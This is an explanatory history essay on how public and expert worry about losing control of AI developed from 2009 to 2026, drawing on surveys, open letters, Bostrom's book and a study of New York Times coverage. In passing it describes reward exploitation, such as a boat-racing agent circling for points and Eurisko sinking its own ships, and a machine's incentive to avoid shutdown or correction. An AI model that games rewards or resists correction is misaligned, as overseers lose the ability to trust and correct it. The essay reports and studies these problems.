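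By 2026 most Americans thought that AI was moving too quickly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Without answers to the same question from the 2010s, nobody can tell how much of that majority is new.

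People can also answer "too fast" because of different fears, such as unemployment or machines that nobody can stop. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm.

Researchers were far more divided than the public about slowing AI development. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow the development of AI and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. That autumn, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Fifty-five per cent of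 the researchers asked about other people's concerns over future risks from AI attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

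## What researchers and the press wrote

Most surveys recorded how many people worried about AI, but not why. People who wrote books, open letters and articles usually gave their reasons, and their publication dates show whether they were worried before or after deep learning started to work. Their texts are weaker evidence of how common a view was, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to write about it.

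### From the 2009 panel to 2015

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

The AI researchers were much calmer than the biologists had been when they faced a fast series of discoveries and temporarily stopped some experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Researchers openly described AI progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given the hopes of earlier years. The panel recommended telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Some members thought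 the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

The panel still wanted more research on how to predict and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term outcomes, was more cautious than the summary suggests. He told Khatchadourian (2015), for the *New Yorker* article *The Doomsday Invention*, that it was hubris to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for fifty years. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled the general mood as "it's all academic".

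Selman described a very different mood in his 2015 slides. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that about five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, and progress appeared to be "accelerating dramatically". He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. For decades, researchers had built planning and reasoning programs assuming that something else would supply a description of the surroundings. Even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, drove "blind". Once a network could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect it to many of these older programs and make them more useful.

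Selman also credited deep learning. He wrote that its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which he took as support for Moravec's hardware hypothesis. He also listed crowdsourced data, including labels, large engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's Watson, and unprecedented commercial interest. He noted that nobody had predicted deep learning's success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

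This is unusually good evidence that technical advances changed researchers' minds, because the same person reported on both dates and named the advances as the cause. But Selman did not count how many colleagues had done so, and his slides appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of dangers from AI.

Khatchadourian's article attributes the change between 2009 and 2015 to big data and to cheap, powerful video-game processors. In an interview, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said that nearly everyone he talked to had seen progress they had not expected. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, also interviewed, no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge.

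In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, though he allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing.

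Deep learning did not cause all of the surprises. Russell's example was a video of a four-legged robot that kept its balance when somebody kicked it. At the time, engineers mostly designed such robots' control systems by hand. Researchers may therefore have given deep learning some credit for a general impression that hard problems were being solved.

### Two warnings that hardly mentioned the technology

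The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He wrote the article for the British newspaper the *Independent* with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. As evidence of rapid progress, they cited self-driving cars, Watson's victory at *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on mobile phones. They attributed these advances to "unprecedented investments" and better theory. They did not mention chips, data or deep learning, although AlexNet had won its contest a year and a half earlier.

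Their long-term argument was that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. I. J. Good had made the second point in the 1960s. The argument did not depend on recent progress, and they used the new products mainly as a reason to take it seriously now.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the fullest version of that argument. Its central step, as Khatchadourian explains it, is that gathering resources and stopping people from switching it off would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable machine could be dangerous without any malice. Solving this control problem might take longer than building the machine. Bostrom illustrated the danger with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise an owl that will protect them,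 and put off working out how to tame it.

In 1998 Bostrom had based his forecast on the computing power of the brain, but in his 2014 book he wrote that the case for taking the prospect seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". In his opening survey of the field, he mentions faster computers and large datasets as causes of progress in machine learning only in a parenthesis. He describes neural networks as one of many useful techniques and does not name deep learning. He also thought that the experts' median dates for human-level AI left too little chance of a late arrival. He thought Go programs might need about another decade to beat the world champion, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

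The book's history also makes it unlikely that deep learning prompted it. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom was already working on a book about many threats to humanity when the AAAI panel met in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the others. Deep learning probably did help him find readers. Khatchadourian suggests that the book "struck a nerve" because everyday technology increasingly seemed intelligent.

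Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, criticised the omission in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that neural networks had started to work because of the amount of data available, not because of a clever new idea. He therefore worried that a machine could have power over people without surpassing them if its owners had enough of their data, citing IBM's access to more than 100 million patients' records. Bostrom and Lawrence both thought that AI was escaping people's control, but Lawrence meant control over companies, for which new rules on data might be enough.

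### The open letter of January 2015

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people who studied AI risk. On 11 January it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calling for more research on making sure AI systems do what people want.

According to the letter, shared statistical theory, combined with "data and processing power", had produced remarkable successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation and other tasks. It argued that more progress was likely because once an ability becomes commercially valuable, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts further investment. The letter did not mention deep learning by name.

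The open letter described progress as steady and did not say it was speeding up. Galef's announcement of the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), said that "rapid progress" had made the research timely. The difference in wording is small, but the announcement was written for the public, and it lists coverage by the BBC and a dozen other outlets.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, had over 70 signatories on the first day and eventually more than 11,000. Many of the people behind the advances signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Their signatures are weak evidence of fear, because hardly anyone would oppose research on making AI reliable. Oren Etzioni, who later published the poll that supposedly showed experts were not worried,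 also signed.

The same institute's later appeals were much stronger. In September 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call.

### The people who were not worried

Some researchers who knew deep learning best thought the fear was absurd. Andrew Ng, who had helped show in 2009 that neural networks train much faster on GPUs, compared it in 2015 to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun said researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away".

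Etzioni used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" but gave a more careful account of the disagreement. He thought most of it was about time scale. He believed that nobody responsible expected anything like real AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would accept that it might happen eventually. He wanted to see evidence of how fast the field was moving.

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) took a middle position in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, writing in January that AI's growing effectiveness and its spread through daily life had prompted people to think about its risks. That October, in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), they described "slow, yet steady progress" on separate abilities and surprisingly little progress on general intelligence. They traced the fear for human survival to prominent people "mostly from outside of computer science". They did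 not credit hardware, data or deep learning in either article.

Dietterich and Horvitz objected that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about the difficulty of learning and reasoning. For some problems, the number of possibilities doubles with every item added, so a program that checks them all can handle only about ten more items on a computer a thousand times as fast, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Lawrence made a similar point about machine tools. Better tools made better parts, which made better tools, but precision did not increase without limit because each improvement was harder than the last. These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could improve itself indefinitely, but they do not show that it would stop at human level. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that self-improvement could still produce significant jumps in ability.

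They advised studying loss of control even if the risk was very small and distant, but giving more attention to five nearer problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions taken too literally, badly managed handovers between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. A self-driving car that took instructions too literally, for example, might drive at 125 miles an hour when told to reach the airport as quickly as possible.

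Horvitz founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University in 2014 to review the field about every five years for at least a century. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) listed 18 possible topics, including loss of control. He wrote that anxieties should be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", partly because they might lead people to slow down or stop valuable research.

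Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, recall that the organisers had expected to spend several years preparing the first report. Within a few months they shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention too quickly. The 17-member panel published its report in September 2016. It credited recent progress to large amounts of data, cloud computing, better hardware for sensing, and deep neural networks, and concluded that each application needed years of specialised work.

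Barbara Grosz, who chaired the study's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, defended that view in December 2018. They wrote that people assume a machine able to drive a car could learn to fold laundry, but that the two tasks require very different methods. They called a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "science fiction". OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later, and single models now do many unrelated tasks. Grosz and Stone were right about laundry, which has been much harder to automate than language.

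The 2016 report is weak evidence against the risk of losing control of AI. The panel had decided in advance to focus on specialised systems in North American cities up to 2030 and to give little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

The table shows what each of these writers credited for the progress and what they thought about control. Khatchadourian's article is not in the table because it mainly reports other people's opinions.

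| Text | Credited for recent progress | View of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | None of the three | Sceptical, but wanted research |
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | None of the three | Possibly the end of humanity |
| Bostrom, opening chapter, 2014 | Hardware and data, in passing | Possibly the end of humanity |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | Hardware and data | Wanted research |
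| Selman, 2015 | Hardware, data and deep learning | Wanted safeguards |
| Dietterich and Horvitz, October 2015 | None of the three | Very small and distant, but worth studying |
| One Hundred Year Study, 2016 | Hardware, data and deep learning | Largely outside its scope |

The writers who raised the strongest alarm paid the least attention to the technical advances, and those who described the advances most fully were calmer. Seven texts are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits Selman's account better than the simpler explanation that GPUs and big data frightened researchers. The fear already existed outside the field, and the advances persuaded more researchers to take it seriously.

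### How the worried side replied

Russell's favourite reply was a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking. Russell told AI researchers that the breakthroughs they still needed could also come overnight, and that companies were spending billions to find them.

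The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong. AI's founders made the opposite mistake with forecasts that were too optimistic.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave a better reply, one that does not depend on a date, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They compared research on AI safety to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. Their argument assumed only a non-negligible chance of very capable AI in the foreseeable future. This answers Feigenbaum and Ng fairly well, but how much safety research is worth doing depends on how likely the harm is, and the two sides still disagreed about that.

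Bostrom complained that his critics thought either that controlling a superintelligent machine was hopeless or that engineers would solve the problem automatically. Both groups could conclude that nobody needed to do anything yet.

### What they offered as evidence that control lagged

None of these writers measured how quickly people were learning to control AI. Their most common evidence was that few people were trying. Hawking and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that there was little serious research on the dangers outside non-profit institutes, and named four such institutes. Tegmark had helped found one of the four, so he was not a neutral judge, but nobody seems to have named a large research programme that they overlooked.

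The field began to grow soon afterwards. On 15 January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Researchers evidently wanted to do this work when funding was available. The sums were small compared with spending on AI itself. Google had paid more than four times Musk's donation for the three-person company behind AlexNet. A small budget does not prove that the ability to control AI was falling behind, because some of the necessary research might have been inexpensive, and ordinary engineers also work on making systems reliable.

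Russell, Dewey and Tegmark distinguish proving that a system meets its requirements from choosing the right requirements. A proof shows that the system will behave in a certain way if its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. The system can still do harm if those assumptions are false, or if it does what its designers specified but not what they wanted. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to collect as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. Nobody can prove that a requirement captures what people want, because what people want has no formal definition.

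Russell and colleagues also considered how people could correct a mistake after switching a system on. If a machine chooses whatever actions best complete its task, it has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a new task, since either would leave the original task unfinished. A system without this tendency is called corrigible, and they thought researchers could make progress on designing one. They noted that little work had been done on the related question of whether a machine that has learned a human concept would still apply it correctly in a completely new situation.

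These arguments were about systems that did not yet exist. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to connect the arguments more closely to ordinary machine learning. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways an office-cleaning robot could cause an accident.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
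| Harmful side effects | Knock over a vase because going through it is quicker |
| Exploiting the reward | Cover up a mess, if its reward is for seeing no mess |
| Too little supervision | Throw away a mobile phone because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Unsafe experiments | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

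The paper's main contribution was to suggest experiments for each problem, so that researchers could measure progress. It reported no results of its own. Six months later OpenAI published a real example of an exploited reward. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

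Such behaviour predates deep learning. Khatchadourian describes Eurisko, a 1981 program that designed fleets for a naval war game. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant to be destroyed. After the organisers changed the rules, it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Deep learning made the problem more important because it let programs take on more tasks. It also made the problem harder to inspect because nobody writes the rules that a network follows.

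Bostrom's best example of a real accident involved fairly simple software. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs began selling contracts to one another at high speed, and within minutes the American stock market had lost about a trillion dollars in value. One program had treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, normally a sensible assumption. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon started to recover. The example supports both sides, since the programs acted too fast for people to intervene, but engineers had foreseen the danger and installed a safeguard that worked.

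By 2026 outside reviewers could examine companies' own evidence. On 20 October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and it gave less credit to safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out the problem. The review is better evidence that control lags behind ability than anything available in 2015, but it covers one company at one time and does not show whether the gap has grown.

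### Thirty years of the New York Times

The texts discussed so far are a handful that became well known. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2016, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all. A program picked out the over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

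Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each paragraph. They rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, each on a five-point scale, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One of the concerns was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems. The work cost $3,825, at 15 cents per worker for each paragraph.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. The share of articles that mentioned AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016, according to HackerNoon. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds increased after 2009.

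The specific concerns changed much more than the general mood. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Concerns about ethics and lost jobs also grew, as did hopes for health care. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then became less common. When they appeared in recent articles, they often referred to past disappointments.

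The newspaper's coverage of AI also expanded, so the number of articles expressing the fear grew faster than their share of that coverage. If the share had stayed constant after 2009, the newspaper would still have printed such articles about four times as often by 2016.

The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change its share considerably in the early years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present even if only one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI by personally checking the paragraphs.

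| Workers who had to agree | Ticked paragraphs that really expressed the concern | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

When one worker's vote was enough to count a paragraph, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were mistakes. The figure of 100 per cent in the last column is also too high, because the researchers only checked paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. Fear of losing control is vaguer than a reference to a military drone, so workers may have made more mistakes with it. A constant error rate would not create an upward trend by itself, but workers who had heard about superintelligence in the news might have seen the fear more readily in articles they could tell were recent.

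The ratings of optimism are also uncertain. Fast and Horvitz report 70 per cent agreement on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. If 70 per cent of articles are optimistic, two workers who guess at random in that proportion will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the reported agreement is only moderately better than chance. The balance of optimism and pessimism is therefore less certain than the rise in coverage, which a computer could largely count.

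One newspaper's coverage also may not reflect what the public believed. To check, Fast and Horvitz used the workers' answers to train a program to recognise paragraphs about loss of control by their wording. They applied it to every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a sample of 100 posts, about 80 per cent of those it identified as expressing fear of loss of control did so. The share of posts expressing this fear rose in much the same way as in the newspaper.

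The Reddit result makes it unlikely that the trend merely reflected the interests of a few *New York Times* journalists. But Reddit's users read and share news stories, so their posts are not independent evidence, and the users were not typical of the population in those years. The Reddit data also cover only the last five years, so the comparison with the 1980s is based on the newspaper alone.

### Films, books and famous speakers

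Fast and Horvitz wrote that the cause of the rise in 2009 was unclear. They noted that it followed the revival of neural networks in speech and language and a front-page story about the AAAI panel. Deep learning is an unlikely explanation for the start of the rise, because in 2009 hardly anyone outside a few research groups knew that deep networks were improving speech recognition, and AlexNet was three years away. Deep learning can explain more of the growth after 2012.

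A front-page story in the *New York Times* made the sceptical AAAI panel sound more worried than it was. The headline was "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and the story described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI. Fast and Horvitz use the article as an example of growing fear. Horvitz had called the meeting partly to find out whether such fears were justified, and the article about it became one of the best-known reports of them.

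Science fiction is another possible influence. Wilks (2019) argued in a lecture at Gresham College in London that it had helped to motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's book. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he disliked science fiction, though people can absorb ideas from a genre they dislike. Hawking and his co-authors opened their warning with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. The film probably explains when the warning was published, but the warning's argument came from Good.

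The newspaper data give only limited support to this explanation. References to AI in fiction became more common over the 30 years, but AI was most strongly associated with science fiction as a subject in the early 1990s, when coverage was falling towards its low point. Frightening films about machines had been popular for decades without producing an increase like the one after 2009.

Public comments by famous people fit the dates of 2014 and 2015 much better. Musk and Bill Gates both recommended Bostrom's book, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Hawking repeated the book's warning. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015 that the subject had suddenly gained public attention over the past year as several such people spoke about it. One of the articles that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate the new ethical concerns is about why Musk and Hawking were worried.

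The effect of famous people on the worry about AI is hard to separate from the effect of technical advances, because some of those people were following the technology closely. Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and said he did so to keep an eye on AI. Hawking wrote with Russell, whose colleagues were telling him about progress they had not expected. A reader who became worried after seeing Musk's name in a headline may never have heard of a GPU, but the headline might not have appeared if DeepMind's programs had failed.
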